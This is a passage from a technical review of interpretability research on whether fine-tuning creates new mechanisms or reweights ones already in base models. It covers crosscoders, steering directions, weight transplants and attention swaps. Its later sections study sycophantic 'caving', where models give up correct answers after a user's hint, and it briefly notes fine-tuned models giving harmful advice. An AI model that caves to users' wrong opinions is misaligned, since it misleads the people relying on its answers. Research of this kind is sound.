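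Fine-tuning can also leave the heads in place and reverse what they do. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sentences that end with the repeated name, as in "Kristi gave it to Kristi". After five passes, the margin had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the heads that had lowered the right name's score now lowered the repeated name's. The heads that used to steer the name movers had almost no effect. Chhabra and colleagues found a few additional heads but describe the change as corruption of the existing mechanism. That description is fair by the component criterion, but the mechanism is new by the algorithm criterion because a step has dropped out and the rule for choosing a name has reversed.

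A few passes of training on normal sentences restored the original roles. This is weaker evidence that the old mechanism had survived than Jain and colleagues' retraining experiments provide, because it lacks a comparison with a model that had never learned the task.

### From the same role to the same algorithm

The role tests show whether heads carry an object, a letter or a position, but algorithms that differ in other ways can give the same results. For example, every prompt in the box task has seven boxes, so the third box from the start is always the fifth from the end. If the base model counted from the start and Goat counted from the end, the position test would give their heads the same role.

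Prakash and colleagues tested what "position" means by varying the alternate prompt. When the prompt had an extra box at the end, the model gave the answer predicted by counting from the start 31% of the time. When the extra box was at the start, the model gave the answer predicted by counting from the end 25% of the time. These results slightly favour counting from the start, but no variation exceeded 38%. When the alternate prompt said that the object was *not* in the box, the figure was 18%, so the heads seem to carry more than a number. They acknowledge that they haven't fully characterised the positional information. They also report only one set of these results, so we can't tell whether the tuned models count in the same way as the base model.

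There are also alternatives to counting. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three ways to answer "What does Ann love?" after a list of people and the things they love:

- A positional mechanism works out that Ann is, say, second in the list and retrieves the second thing.
- A lexical mechanism looks for the thing that goes with the name Ann.
- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if that word is in the text.

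The researchers designed pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms predict different answers after patching. In lists of twenty, position determined the answer almost completely at the beginning and end, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. For one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, they also tried to predict the probabilities of the possible answers after patching. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all answers as equally likely (0.50). Predictions based on a mixture of the three mechanisms scored 0.95.

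None of the tests in the box study could have detected a reflexive pointer. The objects in the alternate prompt don't occur in the original one, so a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. Yet Gur-Arieh and colleagues would expect a pointer here. The letter M comes after the word "key" in the prompt, and attention can't reach later tokens, so the lexical mechanism can't store the letter at "key".

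The letter test has a gap too. In Prakash and colleagues' example, as in the table above, the alternate prompt asks about a box that its own description never mentions, so a head that carries the letter only after finding an earlier mention would fail the test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied newer, instruction-tuned models and didn't compare them with their base models, so their results don't show that Llama-7B uses pointers or that arithmetic training changed how it answers. But if Goat relied more on pointers and less on position than Llama-7B, the three role tests could still have given the same roles for both models. Whether such a shift counts as a new algorithm again depends on the level of detail we choose.

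Even the established roles are approximate. Haklay and colleagues, who include four of the original study's five authors, report that several value fetchers don't consistently behave as described.

Group D has no established role in any of the models. It grew more than any other group, from 5 heads to 39 in Goat and 38 in FLoat. Removing it lowers accuracy by 8 points in the full base model, 20 in Goat and 14 in FLoat. Removing a larger group would naturally lower accuracy more, but the tuned models do depend more on whatever these heads do. Groups B and C carry position in every model, which limits how much group D's contribution can have changed, but group D may also supply something else.

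*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) again finds four groups of heads for this kind of description, so the layout is probably not an accident of one search. But the layout doesn't show which algorithm the heads carry out. A more direct test would be to run prompts like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on Llama-7B, Goat and FLoat, and see whether the mix of position, letter and pointer changes with fine-tuning.

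## Comparing the features a model represents

Copying activations from Goat into Llama-7B gave only indirect evidence about features. To apply the feature criterion directly, researchers need a list of each model's features and a way to match the two lists.

### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of candidate features for one model. Each feature is a direction, and each of the model's activations is approximately the sum of a few of these directions. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions. Entries in separate dictionaries for two models are hard to match, so in 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models.

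Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Leaving out constant terms, a crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Each f measures how active a feature is on the text, and both models share it. The decoder vectors b and c are what the feature adds to each model's activations. If a feature is no help in reconstructing the base model's activations, its b should shrink to nothing. The relative norm difference compares the lengths of the two vectors:

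Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖)]

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Features with other values get no label. The cut-offs are looser than the names suggest, since a feature counts as chat-only even when its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector, which gives a Δ of 0.9.

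### How shared features come to look new

The original crosscoder's training loss includes an L1 penalty of f × (‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for each feature to keep the number of active features small. The Gemma crosscoder trained with this penalty had 3,176 chat-only features. Minder and colleagues showed two ways the penalty can make a feature look new.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and each decoder vector adds its own length plus the square of the error it leaves to the loss. Omitting the feature from the base model adds 0.4² = 0.16, while reproducing it fully adds 0.4. The lengths that minimize the loss are 0 for the base vector b and 0.5 for the chat vector c. The crosscoder therefore gives Δ = 1, although the true strengths would give 0.8, which is too low for a chat-only feature.

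In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector. The reconstruction stays the same, and so does the penalty, because it adds up the vectors' lengths. But the result looks as if fine-tuning had deleted one feature and created another. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mostly on different texts, so the models seem to represent the same thing in the same way but use it on different inputs, which counts as reweighting.

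To find features wrongly classed as chat-only, the researchers took each feature's chat vector and found the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations when the feature was active. They did the same for the chat model and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the vector's direction is missing from the base model on those texts, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Of the 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6.

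The remedy was a different way of limiting the number of active features. BatchTopK keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and doesn't charge for the length of their vectors. Splitting a shared feature now uses up two places instead of one. Only 134 chat-only features remained, and only one of them had a ratio above 0.6. The same thing happened with other models:

| Original model and its further training | Tuned-only features, L1 | False (ratio above 0.6) | Tuned-only features, BatchTopK | False |
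|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

So a "new feature" can result from the tool, just as a new circuit can result from the edge threshold. The zeros in the last two rows also don't prove that nothing new appeared, because BatchTopK favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is preferred to one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. Counting by ratio also gives different results from counting by length. With BatchTopK, 301 features in the Gemma chat comparison had a ratio below 0.2, more than twice the number of chat-only features. In the medical comparison, 13 features had a ratio below 0.2, although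 none was tuned-only by length.

The surviving chat-only features seem to matter. Some respond to questions about the model's own emotions, to false statements by the user, or to particular kinds of harmful request. About 40% are active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The top half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions at the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

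But a crosscoder's list of new features may miss much of what fine-tuning changed. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in predictions than the part it did reconstruct.

The feature criterion has a more basic problem. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a feature that chat-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different inputs. Their ratio measures whether a direction is present in the base model on texts where the feature is active, so it can be near 0 even if the base model uses that direction on other texts. The test also checks for only one direction, so at best it shows that the direction is new, not that what it represents is new.

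### A direction that makes only one model backtrack

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked in a base model for the source of a fine-tuned model's behaviour. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on reasoning texts written by a stronger model. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, meaning it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, typically after writing "Wait". The base model doesn't do this.

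The researchers collected 300 reasoning texts from the tuned model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same texts and computed a direction from its activations:

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They computed a second direction the same way, from the tuned model's activations. Adding such a direction to a model's activations while it writes is called steering. They measured the effect of steering by counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

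| Direction computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | no backtracking | more backtracking |
| Tuned model | no backtracking | more backtracking |

The base model's direction steered the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. The match is still far from complete, because about 45% of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Some of the similarity may come from computing both directions on the same texts with the same labels.

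Ward and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for the backtracking direction's effect. Directions from other stages of reasoning, such as making deductions or setting up the problem, had much weaker effects. So did adding the average activation or random noise, although noise made "wait" somewhat more common. The base-derived direction doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" at the output, so it probably represents something more abstract than those words.

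It isn't clear what the direction represents. It is present throughout the tuned model's reasoning, even in places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They describe their result mainly as proof that such a representation exists in a base model, and they studied only one pair of models.

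The paper's abstract says that fine-tuning "repurposes pre-existing representations to form new behavioral circuits", and that the tuned models do this "rather than learn new capabilities from scratch". The representation is pre-existing by the feature criterion, since the direction comes from the base model's own activations. The mechanism appears new by the algorithm criterion, because only the tuned model has a step that leads from this representation to backtracking. We can't apply the component criterion, because Ward and colleagues didn't look for the heads or edges that carry out this step, so "circuits" here doesn't mean circuits found by patching.

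The evidence that the step is new is weaker than the evidence that the representation is old. If backtracking requires two signals at once and the base model produces only one of them, adding more of that one would not cause backtracking, even if the base model could already respond to both together. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would also miss any backtracking the base model expressed in other words.

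Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models. Of the 50 features that most increased the probability of "wait", some were shared and some belonged only to the tuned model, but none belonged only to the base model. This fits a mixture of old and new parts, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that these labels are unreliable for the reasons Minder and colleagues gave.

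Other experiments have found the reverse of Ward's result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, such as false facts about baking. The researchers looked for features specific to each tuned model and added them to the original, which was usually an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. The original normally denied, correctly, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but it agreed that they do when the baking feature was added. Features from models trained on harmful advice similarly made the originals give harmful advice.

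Kassem and colleagues conclude that the original models already had an inactive capability for harmful advice. The experiment more directly shows that the original's later layers already respond to the direction in the right way. It doesn't show that the original ever produces the direction by itself. In Ward's experiment, the base model produces the direction, but its later layers don't turn it into backtracking. Under the feature criterion, Ward's mechanism would count as old and Kassem's could count as new, even though Kassem's models may have needed less new machinery. Kassem's result also varied between models. One model had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, and adding its feature to the original mostly produced more talk about animals in general.

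### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Ward's tuned model learned by imitating another model's reasoning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts and training rewards the ones that succeed. Two recent studies suggest that reinforcement learning relies more on what the base model already has than supervised fine-tuning does.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, with either supervised training on a larger model's solutions or reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Using crosscoders, they found that most features were shared in every comparison. Supervised training produced many features with much longer vectors in the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few.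 A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly preserves and reweights shared features.

Their crosscoders used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some features that appear new may not be. Larger changes in a feature's strength make complete shrinkage more likely, which could exaggerate the difference between the two methods. The learning rate was also fifty times higher for supervised training. Jain and colleagues found that old abilities survived best at low learning rates, so the larger training steps may explain part of the difference.

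Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the improvement on subjects other than mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and kept the features that were much more active in the tuned model across all five non-mathematical benchmarks. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Disabling them made the tuned models fail between 14% and 46% of these questions. Strengthening them in the base models made those models answer between 12.5% and 56% correctly.

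These numbers are hard to interpret because the base models started at 0% on the selected questions and the tuned models at 100%. Anything that changed the answers would therefore look like an improvement in the base models and damage in the tuned ones. Random guessing would get 25% right on a benchmark with four options and 50% on one with two. On PIQA, a held-out benchmark with two options, strengthening the features corrected only 28% and 33%. Equally strong changes to random features would be a useful control.

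In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested reuse by trying to build a reasoning model from a base model. They sorted the tuned model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering direction in the base model for each kind. The base model then wrote the solutions. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the tuned model's activations determined which direction to add.

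This hybrid recovered on average about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and tuned models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for the other five, four of them trained by imitation and one by both methods. The fairest comparison is between two models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. On three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid recovered 49% to 94% of the gap for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 13% to 32% for the one trained by imitation.

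Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, which is reweighting, while imitation also adds new ones. The conclusion about imitation is less secure. A direction that works shows that the base model can carry out a step, but as they acknowledge, a search may fail to find one only because it was too limited.

For the two models that Ward studied, the hybrid recovered essentially nothing (−3%, 1% and −6% on the three benchmarks). One would expect this if the base model represents something relevant to backtracking but can't act on it. It also means that, by Venhoff's test, the base model's own mechanisms explain almost none of the improvement in the pair that provides Ward's example of reuse.

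### When everything is a recombination

One objection to the feature criterion is that it would almost never count anything as new. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the crosscoder's dictionary has 32 times as many features. Any activation, even a random one, can be written as a weighted sum of any 2,304 linearly independent directions. It would therefore be true that the tuned model combines old features differently whatever fine-tuning had done, just as the weighted sum in the two-detector network fitted every pair of weights.

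The design of some tools determines this verdict in advance. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations never fell below 0.96. When Chopra described the same activations using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the two lists of active features fell as low as 0.56.

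Both numbers can be right. The activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because they share a large first value. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. But we can't detect a new feature from even the lower number in Chopra's experiment, because the dictionary contains only features of the original model. Anything new would have to appear as a different mixture of old features or as reconstruction error.

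At the other extreme, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into shared features and features reserved for each model. Kassem and colleagues set aside 80% of their dictionary for unshared features. Reserving features doesn't necessarily produce false discoveries. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, the relative lengths of the reserved features' vectors all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. That is a good minimum check, but comparing a model with a copy trained a little further on its pretraining data would be a harder one.

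For "new" to mean anything, we have to limit which combinations of old features also count as old. Suppose fine-tuning adds a hidden unit to the two-detector network, and this unit is 1 only when a and b are both 1. A weighted sum with a cut-off can already compute this from the old features, because a + b exceeds 1.5 in exactly that case. Now suppose the new unit is instead 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1 (XOR). No weighted sum of a and b with a single cut-off gives the right answer on all four inputs. If we allow only weighted sums with a single cut-off, the first feature is old and the second is new. Allowing any function of a and b would make both old, along with every other property of the input.

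A convincing new feature in a language model would be a property that a linear probe can read from the tuned model's activations but not from any layer of the base model's. The researcher should train a fresh probe on the base model, since the property may lie along a different direction there, and test it on a wide range of texts in case the base model represents the property only in some contexts. Disabling the feature should also change the tuned model's behaviour, because a model can represent a property without using it. The result would still depend on the choice of a linear probe, as Sutter and colleagues' work on non-linear maps implies.

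Reporting how many old features a combination needs would also help. The claim that a supposedly new feature recombines old ones is substantial if two base features predict it on texts not used for fitting, but two thousand might predict a random direction just as well. Minder and colleagues' feature for false statements by the user would be a good candidate for this test, because the base model may well distinguish true statements from false ones without using the direction the chat model uses.

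## Exchanging weights and attention between training stages

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture, so every weight matrix in one has a counterpart in the other, and researchers can exchange them. If fine-tuning built a behaviour into some part of the model, copying that part's tuned weights into the base model should bring over some of the behaviour. Copying the base weights back into the tuned model should take some of it away. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, measure the effect of such a transplant as a share of the whole difference between the two models:

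effect = [F(base with tuned part) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

Here F is any score of how strongly a model shows the behaviour.

### What a transplant can show

Asiaee pointed out that cross-model activation patching credits a head with any change that merely passes through it. Transplanting the head's weights avoids this because it copies only what the head does with its input.

Sun and colleagues compared activation patching with weight transplants on Llama models that had learned to follow instructions such as writing only in capital letters. Patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while transplants identified mostly MLP neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their tuned weights into the base model produced little of it. The heads seem to collect and route a signal that the early neurons produce.

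A transplant can also fail to reveal something that training built, and the direction of the transplant matters for the same reason as in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates. If the behaviour needs two tuned parts at once, copying only one of them into the base model has no effect. If either tuned part is enough on its own, restoring the base weights in only one of them leaves the behaviour unchanged.

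Mixed models may also fail because their parts no longer fit together, so a transplant that moves the behaviour is easier to interpret than one that doesn't. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found that their mixed models sometimes fell back on common words such as "the". They taught models facts about invented films, then ran the base model with the fine-tuned weights at only some of the tokens. Using those weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost none. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), copying a single head's weights from a mature model into an earlier pretraining checkpoint closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between them.

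### Heads that respond to a hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied models that give up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They call this caving. The hint can be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that pairs the same question with a wrong answer.

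The researchers took questions on which a hint had switched a tuned model's answer from right to wrong. At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on the same question without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many answers this restored. They then replaced the outputs of the top eight heads together, mostly on switches they hadn't used for the ranking. This reversed 69% of the switches in Gemma 2 9B, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

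The four kinds of hint rely largely on the same heads. In the two models tested, heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that kind caused. The circuit explains less in Qwen 2.5 14B, where the top eight heads reversed only 44% of switches, and on open trivia questions, where the circuit's heads reversed 16% in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin call some of the heads "readers" because they attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option. They call others "writers" because patching them restores many answers, although these heads attend mostly to other tokens. The "reader" label is uncertain, since the letter also appears in the list of options and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose it.

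### Restoring the base model's weights

To test whether post-training had built caving into these heads, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the tuned model. Query weights determine what a head looks for, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3 8B, built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, caved on 80% of a fixed set of hinted questions, and on 81% to 82% with the base weights copied in. With the same change, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B went from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying a whole attention layer made just as little difference, as did copying the key and value weights in Tulu.

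As a check on the method, the researchers copied Tulu's tuned weights for early layers into the base model and tested it in chat format:

| Tuned weights in the base model | Caving | Correct without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 3% |
| MLPs of the first two layers | 57% | 22% |
| All of the first twelve layers | 90% | 72% |
| All layers (the tuned model) | 80% | 74% |

Transplants can therefore change caving in this set-up. The check is arguably more informative than the test it supports, because it suggests that much of what makes the tuned model cave in chat format lies in the early layers, as Sun and colleagues found for following instructions. But the check doesn't isolate caving, because the ability to answer the questions at all rises along with caving.

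The result for the heads has gaps. The patching experiment used eight heads and the transplant used six, and only one of the three Llama readers is among the eight. At least four of the eight therefore kept their tuned weights when the researchers copied individual heads. Changes elsewhere in the tuned model could also have been enough to sustain caving. Gupta, Zhang and Jin claim only that "post-training does not build the circuit we identify", and they allow that it may change these heads and other parts of the model.

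### Active in plain text but not in chat format

Tuned models often seem to cave to hints more than base models because researchers test both in chat format, with special markers around each turn. Many base models can barely answer questions in that format. The comparison looks quite different in plain text, which both kinds of model can read. The table shows caving on questions that both models answered correctly without a hint.

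| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat, base | Chat, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, tuning seems to have taught Llama and Gemma to cave, but in plain text it made them cave less. OLMo 2 caves more after tuning in both formats, though its increase in plain text isn't significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

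A base model needs very little training to cave in chat format. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, its caving rate rose from about 20% to between 86% and 94%. The Tulu model, whose supervised fine-tuning used 939,000 examples, caved 80% of the time. In the lightly tuned models, the eight heads from Llama's chat version reversed 54% to 73% of the switches, while random heads reversed at most 3%. Even 200 examples of code raised the caving rate to between 81% and 91%, although the eight heads then reversed only 37% to 58% of the switches.

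The base model can also cave in chat format without further training. Eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised its caving rate from 22% to 69%. Patching three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the switches that the dialogue made possible. This is the best evidence that the mechanism existed before post-training, because all the weights belong to the base model.

The effect also depends on the chat roles, and it disappeared when the researchers wrote the same eight exchanges as plain questions and answers. On the 41 questions that the base model answered correctly after either version, hints switched 46% of the answers when the exchanges had roles and none when they didn't. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 17% and 0%. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons.

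The dialogue and the fine-tuning probably produce caving partly by getting the model to answer questions, since a model that never picks an option can't switch to another one. But answering correctly isn't enough to produce caving. After the version without roles, the base model answered 53 questions correctly, and hints switched none of those answers.

### Swapping attention between two stages

Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 have public checkpoints after each stage of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gupta, Zhang and Jin measured a model's susceptibility, or how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option. Susceptibility rose from the DPO to the RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests,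 and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where RL changed the weights 1/45 as much as in the 8B model.

To find out what had changed, the researchers ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and gave one of them (the receiver) the attention patterns of the other (the donor) in six middle layers, just below the lowest reader. An attention pattern records how much each head draws on each token. Everything else in the receiver stayed as it was. If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

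M = [S(receiver with donor's attention) − S(receiver)] / [S(donor) − S(receiver)]

Each pair of numbers in the table gives M for the two directions of the swap, on 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. The hint was always a suggested answer.

| Layers swapped | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Layer with the main writer | 0.68, 0.64 | (also a reader layer) |
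| Middle layers and writer layer | 0.88, 0.89 | (also a reader layer) |
| Three reader layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| 20 random sets of six other layers | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

In Tulu, the shares of the difference moved by swapping the middle layers and the writer layer separately add up to about 1.4, but swapping both together moves only 0.9 of it, so much of the same difference must pass through both places. The difference is also small in absolute terms. It was about 0.06 in a related test with the same kind of hint, so moving 70% of it would change the probability of the hinted option by about four percentage points.

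Swapping attention doesn't transplant any weights. The attention patterns in the middle layers depend on earlier layers, so the weights that RL changed could be in those earlier layers. Swapping only the queries moved 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu, but queries also depend on earlier layers. Like activation patching, these swaps show where the difference passes through the model, but not where training changed the weights to produce it.

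The researchers set pass-or-fail rules before many of their tests, in a log without external timestamps, and they list thirteen that the results didn't meet. The most important one required the swap in the middle layers to move more than twice as much as the strongest control, but in Tulu two sets of random layers moved between 0.63 and 0.74. Both sets contained layer 17, which holds the main writer, so the researchers drew the 20 new sets in the table without that layer. Layer 17 is a reasonable explanation for the failure, and the researchers fixed the new rule before running the new controls, but they tested the explanation on the same questions that had suggested it.

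Seven more of the unmet rules concern attention or the middle layers:

| Intervention | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale attention to the hint until the readers' attention matches the other stage | M of at least 0.6 in all four cases | 0.51 in one Tulu case |
| The same, in the middle layers only | At least 0.6 of the effect of scaling everywhere | 0.54 in one OLMo case |
| The same, at the readers only | M of at least 0.6 | 0.36 and 0.37 in OLMo, about 0 in Tulu |
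| Swap only the values | M below 0.3 | 0.38 and 0.33 in Tulu |
| Add one fixed shift to the queries in each layer | M of at least 0.3 | 0.23 and 0.24 in OLMo |
| Swap random layers, with new kinds of hint | M below 0.3 | 0.47 in one Tulu case |
| Scale the middle layers' attention in base models | Susceptibility rises at every step | Fell from 0.34 to 0.32 at OLMo's last step |

The other five concern stronger hints, the effect of reasoning before answering, how much readers attend to the hinted letter, conversations where the user challenges an answer, and commercial models.

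Several of these results are near misses, but the one for the reader heads changes the interpretation. In Tulu, the researchers could make these heads attend to the hint as much as they do in the other checkpoint without moving susceptibility towards that checkpoint's level. RL therefore can't have strengthened the effect of hints just by making these heads attend to them more. The swap in the middle layers held up better with new kinds of hint. In the three cases where the checkpoints differed measurably in susceptibility, it moved susceptibility by 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference.

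### Two studies that compare heads without moving weights

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which a user's wrong opinion changes a model's correct answer. They found early attention heads that carry the opinion and later heads that retrieve the answer. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both versions, but the chat model's ten strongest early heads had an effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

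Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the heads that carry an opinion. Selecting the heads that are strongest in the chat model exaggerates the increase, but the late heads show no increase under the same selection, so selection can't easily explain all of it. A bigger concern is that the base model's input was plain text while the chat model's was in chat format, so some of the amplification may come from the format rather than the weights. Running the chat model on plain text would help separate the two.

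They also found that the model's response to a challenge without a suggested answer, such as "Are you sure?", relies on largely different heads from its response to a stated opinion. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same. Evidence that one of these mechanisms existed before post-training therefore doesn't show that the other did, although both produce what people call sycophancy.

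Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied how well models follow a text that contradicts what they have memorised. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with nine recipes. In each of the six resulting models they compared with the starting model, seven or eight of the eight most important attention heads were the same. A task that required recalling facts shared none of these heads. But the overlap was just as high after recipes that hardly improved the behaviour, so it shows that training preserved the heads, not that the improvement came from them.

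Before training, Gupta and Gupta had also computed a direction in the starting model that separates following the text from relying on memory. Adding it to the starting model recovered 35% of the improvement from DPO without serious side effects. Subtracting it from the DPO model lowered the share of answers that followed the text to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction. For the model given supervised training on contradictory texts, the shares were 27% and 67%.

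The starting model followed the text 47% of the time, so subtracting the direction removed more than the improvement. That would happen if following a text always depended on this direction, regardless of what training added. The 35% is better evidence of reuse, but it leaves most of the improvement unexplained. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that they can't rule out new computation they didn't measure. Their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so a "pre-existing" mechanism here may not have existed in the base model.

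### The mechanism and its trigger

A mechanism can exist in a model and still not run on a given kind of prompt. We can describe the effect of a hint roughly as

effect of the hint = t × s

where t is how far the prompt's format activates the circuit and s is how strongly the circuit acts once it is active. In the Llama base model, t is high in plain text and close to 0 in chat format. Fine-tuning on 200 examples raises t in chat format. This is a form of reweighting. Unlike Jain and colleagues' wrapper, which alters the result of an old computation, a trigger determines whether the computation runs at all.

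If we test only in chat format, we can't distinguish a rise in t from a rise in s or from a new circuit. We can distinguish them by also testing in a format where the base model's mechanism already runs. The comparisons between the DPO and RL checkpoints used only chat format, so they don't show whether RL strengthened the circuit or its trigger. Repeating them in plain text would be an easy way to find out.

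The trigger could also be a new circuit. Patching between a prompt with a hint and the same prompt without one can't find it, because both prompts have the same format and anything that responds only to the format cancels out. Post-training could have built a complex mechanism for recognising a chat, even though it didn't build the circuit that Gupta, Zhang and Jin identified.

The trigger seems fairly simple. About 200 examples, or 50 training steps, are enough to create it, and a single direction can reproduce its effect. The researchers subtracted the base model's average activation at layer 12 from the tuned model's, on prompts without hints, and added the difference to the base model. Caving rose to 87%, compared with 78% in the tuned model and 18% with a random direction. However, the steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79% for the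 tuned model. In Ward and colleagues' study of backtracking, steering had no such effect on the base model.

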